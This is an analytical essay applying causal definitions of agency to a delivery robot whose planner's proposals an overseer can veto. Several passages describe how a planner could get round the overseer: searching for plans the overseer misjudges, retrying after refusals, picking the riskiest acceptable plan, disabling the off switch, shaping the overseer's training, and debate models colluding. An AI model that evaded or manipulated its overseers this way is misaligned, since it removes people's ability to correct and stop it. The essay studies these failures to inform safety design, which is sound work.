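In the thread under *Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem*, Paulson replied to his critic that the planner had no information during training that it would have to deal with an overseer. Training strengthens whatever brings success. In a training environment without an overseer, finding plans that an overseer would misjudge brings no extra success, so the planner has had no practice at it. This weakens the comparison with an employee, who knows that managers exist and has probably learned what hers will approve. The reply no longer applies if the planner keeps learning with the veto in place, and the outcome then depends on the learning algorithm.

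But the planner in the four-plan example needs no such practice. It proposes the tunnel because that is its second choice, and the overseer happens to misjudge that plan. The robot would still end up in the tunnel if the planner had no information about the overseer, as long as the code kept presenting plans in order. Paulson's reply therefore offers more protection when the planner can make only one proposal.

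The reply also relies on the planner being unable to work out for itself what it never practised. This may be true of a planner that has learned a fixed response to each kind of situation. It is less plausible for the kind the critic has in mind, which models the world and searches for plans. Once a road closure is on its map, a route planner can find a detour with the same search that found the old route, even if it has never practised with that closure. Similarly, a planner whose model of the world included the overseer could search for plans that the overseer would accept, without further training.

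For this to happen, the planner would need some evidence that the overseer exists. A record of refusals in its input would be enough. General knowledge might be too, since a planner built from a language model may have learned from its training text that developers put checks on AI systems. The planner would also have to predict the overseer's verdicts fairly well and score plans by what would happen if it proposed them. A planner that scored plans as if the robot were certain to carry them out could propose disabling the switch even if it knew about the overseer.

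Designers have some influence over this. They can leave refusals out of the planner's input, though a planner that sees through the robot's cameras may notice that the robot hasn't moved. They can keep the overseer's workings secret. They can also try to train a planner that ignores the possibility of refusal, but they can't be sure that training has produced one. Gwern says the danger of planning processes arising inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training only to predict text. The example shows that a model can acquire abilities its designers did not specifically train, although imitating an agent is not the same as outwitting an overseer.

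A planner that can predict the overseer does not need retries. Political scientists have studied the same situation in bargaining between a legislature that proposes bills and a president who can veto them, and between a school board and the voters who must approve its budget. Suppose the board wants to spend $20 million, the voters would like $12 million, and a rejected budget means spending last year's $10 million. If the voters prefer whichever figure is closer to their own, they will accept anything between $10 million and $14 million. A board that knows this proposes slightly less than $14 million and gets it approved on the first attempt, leaving the voters hardly better off than if they had refused. A planner that knew the overseer would misjudge the tunnel could likewise get 9 by proposing the tunnel first.

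Uncertainty about the overseer would make the planner more careful. Suppose the planner estimates a 5% chance that the overseer would accept disabling the switch, a 60% chance for the tunnel and a 95% chance for the corridor. If it can make only one proposal and must stay idle if refused, the plans' expected values are 0.5, 5.4 and 6.65, so its best choice is the harmless corridor. It would choose the tunnel only if it put the tunnel's chance of acceptance above about 74%. If it can retry without penalty, it has no reason for this caution. It can propose disabling the switch first, then the tunnel, and the corridor only if both are refused.

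## A test by intervention: which parts adapt

How a planner deals with an overseer depends partly on what it would propose if the overseer were different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of counterfactual to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation.

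A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense. If it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different amount. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent. It stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug would, but it wouldn't be any bigger if the pipe were wider.

The definition builds on Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, but it depends on more than what a system actually does. Under an earlier proposal, something is an agent if a goal gives a short description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this could make the rock an agent, since "keeps the water back" describes the rock very well. The proposal also fails for a system with only two possible actions, because its behaviour is too simple for a goal to shorten the description.

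### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips to the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It may reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The total is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left, so a mouse that wants cheese chooses right.

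Suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. If they go back to putting the cheese mostly on the right, but make the floor so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, it should also choose left, because that is now the most likely way to end up on the right. With both changes, it should choose right again.

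Smaller changes may have no effect. If the chance of slipping rises from 25% to 40%, choosing right still gets the cheese 58% of the time, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy. Experimenters who tried only this change might conclude that the mouse is like the rock. The test therefore needs changes large enough to alter the best policy.

The test for agency also requires that the mouse can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the experimenters put it in the same squares over and over, and that it learns only from earlier rounds. The mouse can then adapt to a change in the cheese's usual location that applies in every round, so this kind of change tests for agency. Moving the cheese in a single round after the mouse has settled on a policy doesn't, because the mouse has no chance to learn about the move.

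### From experiments to a diagram

To make the test precise, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal diagram. Its three ordinary variables, which they call object-level, are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese.

Each of these variables also has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. A mechanised causal graph adds these mechanisms as variables, with arrows between them wherever one responds to another.

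Experimenters can find the arrows by changing one variable, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether another variable responds. Here the decision rule responds to both where the cheese usually is and how slippery the floor is. We can't yet tell from this whether the mouse wants cheese or just likes the right-hand square. Two more experiments help separate these possibilities.

- The experimenters make the cheese equally easy to get from every square. A mouse that wants only cheese then stops adapting to the ice, because its position no longer matters. Its response to the ice was therefore only a means to something else. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so there is nothing to cut there, and the response to the cheese's mechanism passes this check.
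- They move the mouse at random, whatever it chooses. If its decision rule then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because its choice affected whether it got the cheese.

An arrow between mechanisms that passes both checks is called terminal. The variable whose mechanism it points to is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism it starts from is a utility, which means that an agent pursues it for its own sake. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

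Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most important one here is that every agent plays a best response. This means that, whatever the experimenters change, each agent chooses the decision rule that gives it the highest expected utility, given the rules the others follow.

### Two agents in one learning system

Actor-critic learning, a common way to train a system by trial and error, is a useful case for the procedure. One component, the actor, chooses an action. The action changes the state of the world, and that state determines a reward. The other component, the critic, predicts the reward for each possible action. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high predicted rewards and the critic towards accurate predictions. If the critic predicts a reward *Y* for the chosen action and the actual reward is *R*, the critic's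 score is −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the two are equal.

Suppose the left lever pays 2 and the right lever pays 5. The trained critic predicts these amounts, and the actor pulls the right lever. If experimenters swap the payouts and continue training, the critic learns the new amounts and the actor switches to the left lever. But if they hold the critic's predictions at 2 and 5, the actor keeps pulling the right lever however long it trains, because its score is the critic's prediction, not the actual payout.

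So the critic's rule responds directly to how the levers work, and the actor's rule responds to this only through the critic. The test finds two agents. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, the critic's utility is accuracy, and no terminal arrow connects the actor and its utility to the critic and its utility.

Paul Christiano had pointed out to the paper's researchers that one could reasonably draw the same system with the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery. A standard method for working out an agent's incentives is to look for variables on a path from its decision to its utility, since it could have a reason to control these. In this drawing, the critic's predictions affect the predicted reward, which affects the accuracy score. The state of the world and the actual reward aren't on this path, so the method wrongly implies that the system isn't trying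 to influence either of them.

The actor is clearly an agent in the ordinary sense. It pulls the lever that gives more reward, and it would learn to pull the other one if that gave more. The diagram doesn't identify the actor as an agent because it doesn't show that the actor's rule adapts to the critic's.

The two-agent diagram avoids the mistake but doesn't completely solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues point out that the standard method covers only one agent at a time, and that describing what the actor and critic influence together would require a new method. They also mention a coarser diagram with a single agent that pursues the reward. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond later proved in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) that this simplification is valid. In a comment on a forum summary of the paper, also titled *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov likewise preferred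 a single agent, with the action as its decision and the critic as part of the rule behind that decision. These readings differ on how many agents there are, but in all of them the system as a whole influences the reward on purpose.

Someone could make the same mistake with Paulson's robot. If they treat one of its trained models as the agent and the other as fixed surroundings, they may overlook how training has fitted one to the other.

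### Reversing the robot's wheels

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss a planner whose proposals need approval, so this analysis extends their test to that case. The object-level variables are the planner's proposal, the overseer's verdict, the robot's movement, whether the parcel arrives, and whether the off switch still works. The mechanism for the proposal is the planner's decision rule, the mechanism for the verdict is the overseer's decision rule, and the mechanism for the movement is the actuator's code.

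Suppose an engineer crosses two wires in the robot's motors, so that an instruction to turn left now makes the robot turn right. Each part's response depends on whether that part can learn.

| Part | Frozen, with no record of earlier moves | Frozen, with a record of earlier moves | Trained again with the crossed wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Proposes the same turns as before | May notice the error and swap its turns | Learns to swap its turns |
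| Overseer | Gives the same verdicts as before | May notice that safe-looking turns lead somewhere else | Learns which turns now endanger the switch |
| Actuator | Sends the same signals as before | Sends the same signals as before | Sends the same signals as before |

The actuator never adapts, although its programmers might rewrite the code once they saw the robot hitting walls. Kenton and colleagues consider a similar case, in which somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat connected to it still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat, so on their account the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

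They apply the same reasoning to trained models. Most models trained by trial and error would follow a different policy only if somebody retrained them in the changed world. A frozen model is therefore generally not an agent, but the model together with its training is. The actuator together with its programmers would also be an agent, but because of the programmers rather than anything in the robot.

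A frozen planner can act in a goal-directed way without being able to adjust to anything new. It proposes good routes because training selected them for delivering parcels in the building as it was then. This is why the agency can be placed in the training process, even though training finishes before the robot makes its first delivery. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's researchers, took a similar view of reflexes in the discussion of the summary. A spinal reflex doesn't adapt, but it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. He hoped to find a way to pick out "proper agents", which, like people, can adapt without going through evolution or training again.

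### Adapting without new weights

A planner with frozen weights might still be a proper agent if it can learn from its input. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and speed. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They place language models high on this scale because people can teach them some things in a prompt, without changing their weights. They also suggest measuring how well a system adapts by comparing its performance with and without a given change.

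An ordinary response can look like this kind of learning. If the planner's camera shows that the parcel is in another room and the planner goes there, it may be applying its old decision rule to new information. Crossing the wires is a better test because the planner has to learn from its earlier moves that its instructions now have different effects.

The paper's treatment of repeated choices explains why this can count as a change of policy. When a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, its second pick depends on what it picked and won in the first round. If a diagram leaves out the first round, it shows only a second choice whose rule responds to how the machines pay, so the program passes the test even though nobody has edited it. In the same way, if each errand is one round and the planner has a record of earlier errands, its rule for the next errand can respond to the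 crossed wires.

Leventov thought it dangerous to assume that a policy stays fixed within a round, because an agent that can reflect and plan may change its policy after a single event. A planner might change its approach to the rest of an errand after one refusal. Experimenters who changed the overseer only between errands would miss this.

*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) examined what a frozen language model's internal state contained about the mechanism it was dealing with. The researchers could read a good deal about the original mechanism from that state, but the same method gave unstable results after the mechanism changed. This is a reason for caution about how well frozen models adapt, but it isn't direct evidence about a planner's behaviour, since a model might adapt in a way this method doesn't detect.

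*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes another test, which uses actions instead. The test changes a fact that should decide what a language model does and checks whether the action changes to match. It also checks that the action stays the same when only irrelevant details change. The test changes prompts and recorded states, not the effects that actions have on the world, so it doesn't test for agency in Kenton and colleagues' sense. The second check would still be useful for the robot, because a planner that changed its route after the engineer crossed the wires, but also after somebody repainted the motors, might just be erratic.

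### The overseer responds to the planner, but not the other way round

In Paulson's set-up, the planner trains alone. If engineers replaced the overseer with a stricter one and repeated the planner's training exactly, they would get the same planner, so there is no arrow from the overseer's decision rule to the planner's. One could appear if the planner kept learning under the veto. Kenton and colleagues draw a similar arrow for a learner whose actions a person may override.

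The overseer trains on the planner's proposals, so its decision rule adapts to the planner's. Suppose a tunnel has movable metal panels that block the off switch's radio signal when they are up, which is one day in ten. The planner can see the panels, but the overseer sees only the proposed route. If the planner proposes the tunnel every day, nine out of ten of these proposals are harmless, and an overseer that also loses points for blocking harmless routes might do best to accept them. If another planner proposes the tunnel only when the panels are up, every such proposal is harmful and the overseer should reject them all, even though they are worded exactly like the first planner's.

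An ideal overseer that saw everything the planner saw could judge each trip separately, without knowing which planner it was dealing with. A real overseer learns from a limited number of examples, mostly the kind its planner tends to produce, so its weights would probably depend on the planner even if both had the same view of the building.

If we include training, Paulson's robot contains two agents by this test. The planner pursues deliveries, and the overseer pursues a working switch. This doesn't quite fit the view of Paulson's imagined critic that the overseer is part of the planner's surroundings. An overseer in training would change if the planner were replaced, which a lock on a door would not do. Once the overseer is frozen, it is much more like a lock, provided it learns nothing from its input.

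### Where the best-response assumption fails

A planner that ignores the overseer breaks the assumption that every agent plays a best response. In the earlier example with four plans, if the planner can make only one proposal, its best response is to propose the metal-lined tunnel, which the overseer accepts. The planner trained alone proposes disabling the switch instead and gets nothing.

The proof that the procedure finds the correct diagram doesn't cover such a planner. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the procedure will still find a decision, though it may also mislabel other things as decisions. These conditions require, among other things, that the experimenters can make changes that alter the best policy and that the system can respond to them. The planner meets these conditions if the experimenters change the building it trains in. If they change only the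 building where the frozen planner later works, and the planner can't learn from its input, it doesn't respond and the test doesn't find an agent.

A planner that knows nothing of the overseer does not look for plans that the overseer misjudges, although the best-response assumption implies that it would. The assumption is therefore least accurate when the planner is least likely to outwit the overseer.

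The assumption also excludes a less obvious kind of influence. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents in which the first agent's action directly affects the second's utility but not its own. The second adapts to the first, and the second's action affects the first's utility, so the first can still benefit from choosing its decision rule carefully. Their procedure doesn't identify the first as an agent. The planner could have this kind of influence as well as its ordinary influence through proposals. If it proposed the tunnel only on harmless days while the overseer was learning, the overseer might learn to accept the tunnel every time. Best response takes the overseer's rule as given, so it leaves out any benefit to the planner from shaping that rule.

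### When two parts share a score

The procedure gives a wrong answer when different agents have the same utility. Kenton and colleagues show this with an assistance game, in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't observe directly. The person knows their preferences and acts, the robot watches and acts, and then each acts once more. Both get the same utility, which depends on all four actions. The procedure connects the four decisions through this utility and assigns them to one agent, even though the person and the robot make them separately.

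The researchers regard this as an error and hope to correct it. One idea is to check whether the decision rules depend on each other in a circle. A single agent that remembers enough can usually work out its last decision first and then go backwards. The person and the robot can't do this, because the robot doesn't know what the person knew, so the best rule for each depends on the other's rule.

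If engineers trained the overseer on the planner's own reward, the procedure would make the same error and count the two models as one agent. They would still be separate models, and the overseer could catch some of the planner's mistakes, such as a route through a flooded corridor where the robot would get stuck. But an overseer trained to maximise deliveries would approve disabling the off switch if that led to more deliveries. The count would be wrong, but the engineers would learn from it that the two models pursue the same goal.

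Partial overlap can have the same effect. Suppose the overseer loses points whenever it prevents a delivery. If the diagram has one variable for deliveries, and both models pursue it for its own sake, the procedure joins them into one agent even though the overseer also protects the switch. If the diagram gives each model a separate variable for its total score, the procedure finds two agents.

Agents can share a variable without agreeing. Jørgensen and colleagues mention two agents that both care about the number of bicycles in the world, but one wants as many as possible and the other as few as possible. In a diagram with a single variable for the number of bicycles, Kenton and colleagues' procedure would count the two as one agent. So the number of agents the procedure finds doesn't reliably show whether an overseer will resist what a planner wants.

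### The answer depends on the variables

Kenton and colleagues warn that whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the diagram includes. Their example has a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer a workshop builds from it, and the accuracy of its readings. With all three in the diagram, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because people would have built a different one if they measured temperature on a different scale. Without accuracy, the blueprint is still a decision, but the utility is now the finished thermometer.

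The robot's movements are like the thermometer. In the full diagram they aren't a decision, because the actuator's code doesn't adapt to anything. But if the diagram includes only the robot's movements and the delivery of the parcel, the mechanism for the movements covers everything that produces them, including both models and their training. That mechanism responds when the building changes, so the movements become a decision whose utility is delivery. Someone who watches the robot from across the street will therefore find one agent, while an engineer who can change the planner and the overseer separately will find two.

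Some diagrams are still better than others. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that matter for the question, that somebody could measure and change, and that can take any combination of values without logical contradiction. Proposals, verdicts and movements meet these requirements, since engineers could fake a proposal, override a verdict or drive the robot by remote control. Kenton expected coarser variables to usually preserve the finding that some agent is present, but not the number of agents. He had no results to support this.

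The researcher Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton's forum summary (2022), thought the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents. To apply it to a physical system, someone must first decide what counts as a policy, and he doubted that this always has a right answer. Everitt replied that repeating the same situation many times naturally separates what happens in each round from the rules that persist between rounds. He also said the test's main value was to make arguments precise, even where nobody could carry out the experiments.

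Carey's objection is weaker for Paulson's robot than for an animal. The engineers know where each model's weights are, which weights training can change, and what passes from one part to the next. They can retrain the planner with a different overseer, or the overseer with a different planner, and compare the results. The main obstacle is the cost of another training run for each experiment.

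## When the parts together can be described as one agent

Someone watching Paulson's robot from across the street may see one agent, while an engineer finds two. Both can be right if an agent can have other agents as parts. People already talk about companies and states this way. For example, people say that an airline raises its fares to cover the cost of fuel, while the managers who set those fares want promotions and shorter hours.

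The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a group can literally be an agent. He defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are and states representing how it would like them to be, and that can act on both. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors, and one school of international relations treats states the same way. If nobody can explain a firm's behaviour without this assumption, List says, we have a provisional reason to believe that the firm really is an agent, much as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields because their explanations require them. The argument applies even to a firm whose directors quarrel, as long as explaining its behaviour still requires treating it as an agent. Pedestrians on a street don't qualify, because treating them as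 one agent explains nothing, and neither do workers who merely go on strike together. List even regards group agents as a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics.

List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a group's opinions can't simply be its members' opinions added up. If the group is to be rational, its judgement on a question can't in general depend only on what the members think about that question. Suppose a robot has three overseers, and a route is safe if it meets three conditions: the off switch stays within radio range, the floor can bear the robot's weight, and nobody is standing in the way. Each overseer thinks the route fails just one condition, but a different one, so all three think it unsafe. Yet each condition gets two votes out of three. If the code takes a majority vote on each condition and then draws the conclusion, the system accepts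 a route that every overseer would have rejected. The engineers could have the overseers vote on the route itself, which is clearly safer here, but the system's judgements would then be inconsistent, because a majority would accept each condition and also reject the conclusion that follows from them.

*Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley, 2021) argues that the formal conditions behind List and Pettit's wider argument describe neither how groups make judgments nor how they should. The example is only arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on those conditions, but it can't show how common such groups are.

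List is mainly interested in responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law never held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible could have closed this gap, and that AI systems could leave similar gaps even if everyone who built and ran them had been careful. He still holds the people who design, authorise or operate a system responsible for their own part.

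Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group that studies systems made up of people and AIs, calls the general pattern, in which subagents make up a superagent, hierarchical agency. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he uses Dennett's intentional stance as his test, which requires that it be useful to treat both layers as agents. He thinks AI safety lacks a mathematical theory of such systems, comparable to what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. The theory would have to represent goals, beliefs and conflicts between the layers, and use the same kind of object at every level. A theory that treats voters as agents but the result of their vote as a contract would not qualify. He sees some promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that he explains in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Daniel Filan. In this theory, a person who predicts that they will soon be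 holding a cup of tea can make the prediction come true by picking one up, so beliefs also serve as goals. A commenter asked whether the key question was simply whether the agents at the top have the right goals. Kulveit replied that the top layer need not be the more powerful one, and gave the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has only a little agency. The composite robot could likewise be a weaker agent than its planner.

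Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that nothing is an agent except relative to a reference frame. To set the frame, an observer must decide where the system's boundary is, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Behaviour alone doesn't rule out these goals, so the observer needs some further principle to exclude them. In the robot's case, the boundary could go around the planner or around the whole machine. A frozen planner that heads for a parcel in a new place is adapting if any change in output counts, but not if its decision rule has to change. They present this as a philosophical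 argument, and leave an exact definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. An engineer who wants to know what the robot will do after somebody closes a corridor can try two descriptions and see which predicts better. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames.

### Replacing several agents with one

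Jørgensen and colleagues turn this idea into a test. They begin with a detailed causal model that contains all the parts and shows how each part's decision rule responds to the rest. They then look for a simpler model in which one rational agent takes the place of several parts. The parts form a collective agent if the simpler model gives the right answers about what would happen if somebody intervened on the detailed one. A simpler model that passes is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. With the notation slightly simplified, the condition is:

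*P*(τ(*V*) | *D*, *y*) = *P*(*W* | *S*, ω(*y*))

Here *D* is the detailed model with variables *V*, *S* is the simple model with variables *W*, and *y* is a change to one or more mechanisms in *D*. The function τ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and ω does the same for changes. The left side is the result of making the change in the detailed model and then translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the change first and then making it in the simple model. Both sides must give the same probabilities for every change that ω covers, and also when nothing is changed. If a model can settle in more than one way, the equation compares the whole set of possibilities on each side.

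In this framework, an agent is a part whose decision rule is always rational for some utility function. Rational usually means that the rule is a best response to everything else in the model. By this definition, even a rock is rational if we say it values all outcomes equally, because whatever it does is then as good as anything else it could do. A constant utility function like this never leads to a false prediction because it rules out no behavior.

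Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its decision rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This rules out the rock but still allows some empty goals. A machine whose rule changed erratically with its surroundings would pass if we said it valued all outcomes equally. Anyone who uses the test should also check that the proposed goal would make some behaviour irrational.

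### The actor and the critic as a single agent

A group can have a goal that none of its members has, as in actor-critic learning. The actor is trained to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic is trained to predict future reward accurately, so only the two together can be described as an agent that maximises reward.

In the earlier example with two levers, the actor switched levers after experimenters swapped the payouts and the critic learned the new amounts. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match regardless of how likely each action is to lead to a reward. The critic's most accurate prediction for each action is that action's expected reward, so an actor that compares predictions and an agent that compares expected rewards always prefer the same action. The single agent is therefore a valid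 replacement for the pair.

The simple model that replaces the pair has no critic, so it can't represent what would happen if somebody tampered with the critic's predictions. It also assumes that both parts have finished learning. A half-trained critic might predict wrongly, and the pair would then pull a lever that no reward-seeking agent would choose.

Sharing a goal isn't enough to make two parts one agent. In another example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, both get 1 if they both choose 0, and neither gets anything if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both choices would pick 1 for each. The detailed model, with two agents, therefore has two stable outcomes, while the simple model, with one agent, has only one, so the equation fails. It would hold if each agent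 assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt to its choice.

If the overseer is trained on the planner's own reward, Kenton and colleagues' procedure would count the two models as one agent, but they might settle on a poor arrangement that a single agent would avoid. For example, the planner might propose only the stairs because the overseer rejects the lift. The overseer would then never learn that the lift is faster, and would keep rejecting it.

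### When the parts don't adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also give one result that rules out agency at the higher level (Proposition 16). Suppose a simpler model combines several parts into a single decision, and none of the parts' decision rules responds to changes elsewhere. Then the combined decision isn't a non-trivial agent, provided that every setting of the simpler model's mechanisms corresponds to a change somebody could make in the detailed model, and that the translation between the models keeps all the differences between the inputs to the decision.

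However the surroundings change, the parts' rules stay the same, so the parts respond to any given input as before. Since the translation has kept the inputs distinct, the combined decision for any given input also stays the same. Its rule therefore never changes, so it cannot be the rule of a non-trivial agent, which must change at least once.

The condition about inputs matters because recording them carelessly can make a system look like an agent. Suppose a robot has a frozen planner that turns left at red signs and right at blue ones. If the simple model records only that there was a sign, and somebody repaints the red signs blue, the robot seems to have changed its rule when only the colour of the signs has changed.

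Paulson's robot meets the main condition after training if both models are frozen and learn nothing from their inputs, since the actuator's code doesn't adapt either. By this proposition, putting the three parts together wouldn't create an agent. The proposition excludes a system that reorganises its behaviour around a goal when circumstances change, but it doesn't exclude a harmful rule that stays the same. The robot can still take the metal-lined tunnel, where nobody can switch it off, because its frozen rule already leads there.

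### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Exact agreement between two models is a strict requirement, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried measuring how closely a one-agent description fits. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each country uses a voting rule to choose how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the total for all five countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore benefit from some pollution by their own country, with diminishing returns, and are harmed by the total.

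The researchers then reduced the citizens' values of *a* by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium, in which no citizen can do better by changing only their own behavior. They asked whether they could predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the country's, and tested it on 500 others.

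The researchers compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Median voting picks the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. The baseline was a forecast that the changes would have no effect.

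| Voting rule | Error with each country as one agent | Baseline error | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | Cut by 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | Cut by 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | Raised by 9.3% |

The first result was predictable because the sum of citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility. A country that maximises this sum can therefore be described exactly as one agent, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median voting result is more informative because a median vote was not guaranteed to behave like a single person's choice.

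Under the random dictator rule, each draw produces a rational decision because one person makes it. But the next draw may pick someone with quite different preferences, and no single forecast can be close to all of them. Even the baseline error is nearly four times as large as under the other rules. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a translation is difficult to learn for this rule, but this doesn't rule out that someone could find one. They chose simplicity over realism throughout and offer the simulation as a proof of concept.

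### The veto as a rule for combining parts

A veto also turns the choices of several parts into one action, so the same test applies to it. Jørgensen and colleagues don't discuss vetoes, so the following analysis is inferred from their definition.

In the earlier example with four plans, the planner ranks disabling the off switch first, then the tunnel, the corridor and staying idle. The overseer rejects only the first plan. Suppose engineers can cover the robot's receiver so that the switch cannot be disabled, and can also close the tunnel. After each change, they retrain the planner without the overseer so that its rule can adapt. If we describe the system as one agent, that agent never disables its switch, prefers the tunnel to the corridor, and prefers either to staying idle.

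| Change to the building | One-agent prediction | Robot with retries | Robot with one proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tunnel | Tunnel | Idle |
| Receiver covered | Tunnel | Tunnel | Tunnel |
| Tunnel closed | Corridor | Corridor | Idle |
| Both | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |

With retries, describing the parts as one agent with a fixed ranking of plans is right every time. With only one proposal, it is right half the time, and no other fixed ranking would do better. Whether or not the tunnel is open, covering the receiver makes the robot move instead of staying idle, which no fixed ranking allows.

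So the robot is a collective agent if the planner can retry, but not if the planner ignores the overseer and gets only one attempt. The robot can also be described as one agent if the planner can predict exactly which plans the overseer will accept, because it will then propose the best acceptable plan the first time.

However, the planner may only be able to guess at the overseer's verdicts. In that case, with the chances of acceptance used earlier, a planner with one attempt proposes the corridor. An observer could predict this robot well by treating it as an agent that prefers the corridor. But the planner still values the tunnel more, and would propose it if it became confident enough that the overseer would accept. A one-agent description can therefore fit the robot's behavior under every change anyone has tried and still be wrong about what the planner wants. To discover the error,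 engineers would have to change both the building and what the planner believes about the overseer.

The test also doesn't settle whether the composite system wants to keep its switch working or just can't disable it. We could describe the veto as part of the agent's goal, or we could say the agent has the planner's goal but can't choose to disable the switch. Both descriptions predict the same behavior while the overseer is in place. If somebody removes the overseer, the agent's goal changes under the first description, but under the second it only gains an option. The second seems more natural, because the planner's ranking hasn't changed.

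How much freedom the translation should have is a matter of judgement. Jørgensen and colleagues put few restrictions on ω and expect the particular case to supply more. With enough freedom, even the robot with one proposal could pass, because we could say that covering the receiver changed its goal and made it prefer the tunnel to staying idle. But nobody could have used that description to predict that the robot would enter the tunnel. In the table, we assume that a change to the building does not change the goal, which is what makes a goal useful for prediction.

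The answer also depends on whether the planner is retrained. If a frozen planner could read from a map which tunnels were closed and which receivers were covered, the robot could make all the same choices without changing its decision rule. The one-agent predictions would be just as accurate, but Proposition 16 would imply that the robot wasn't a non-trivial agent, as long as the model included the map among its inputs. The owner has the same reason to worry about the tunnel in both cases.

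### What is still missing for language models

Jørgensen and colleagues have so far only proposed applications to language models. They suggest asking when a group of models, each with its own prompt and objective, acts like one agent with a coherent goal. One example is AI debate, in which models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate depends on the models being real opponents. If they colluded, they might form a collective agent with some other aim.

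A planner and an overseer could fail in a similar way. If the overseer came to accept everything the planner proposed, the best one-agent description of the robot would be the planner's goal with no constraint. The framework makes clear what this would mean but doesn't yet include a practical way to detect it in trained models. In the pollution simulation, the researchers wrote the citizens' utility functions themselves. Nobody has such a function for a language model, so engineers would have to estimate the planner's goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit that behaviour equally well.

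Language models are also unlikely to play exact best responses. The framework can accommodate this if a researcher loosens the definition of rationality to include any choice close enough to the best. Learning is harder to accommodate, because the models in the paper describe where a system settles, and agents that learn at the same time can go round in circles without settling. For large systems, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest simplifying the analysis by treating each complete trained policy as one move in a bigger game and applying the test to that game.

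The framework meets one of Kulveit's requirements, because the collective agent is the same kind of mathematical object as its members. It covers beliefs less fully and includes them only when an agent has to judge which other parts are agents and what they want.

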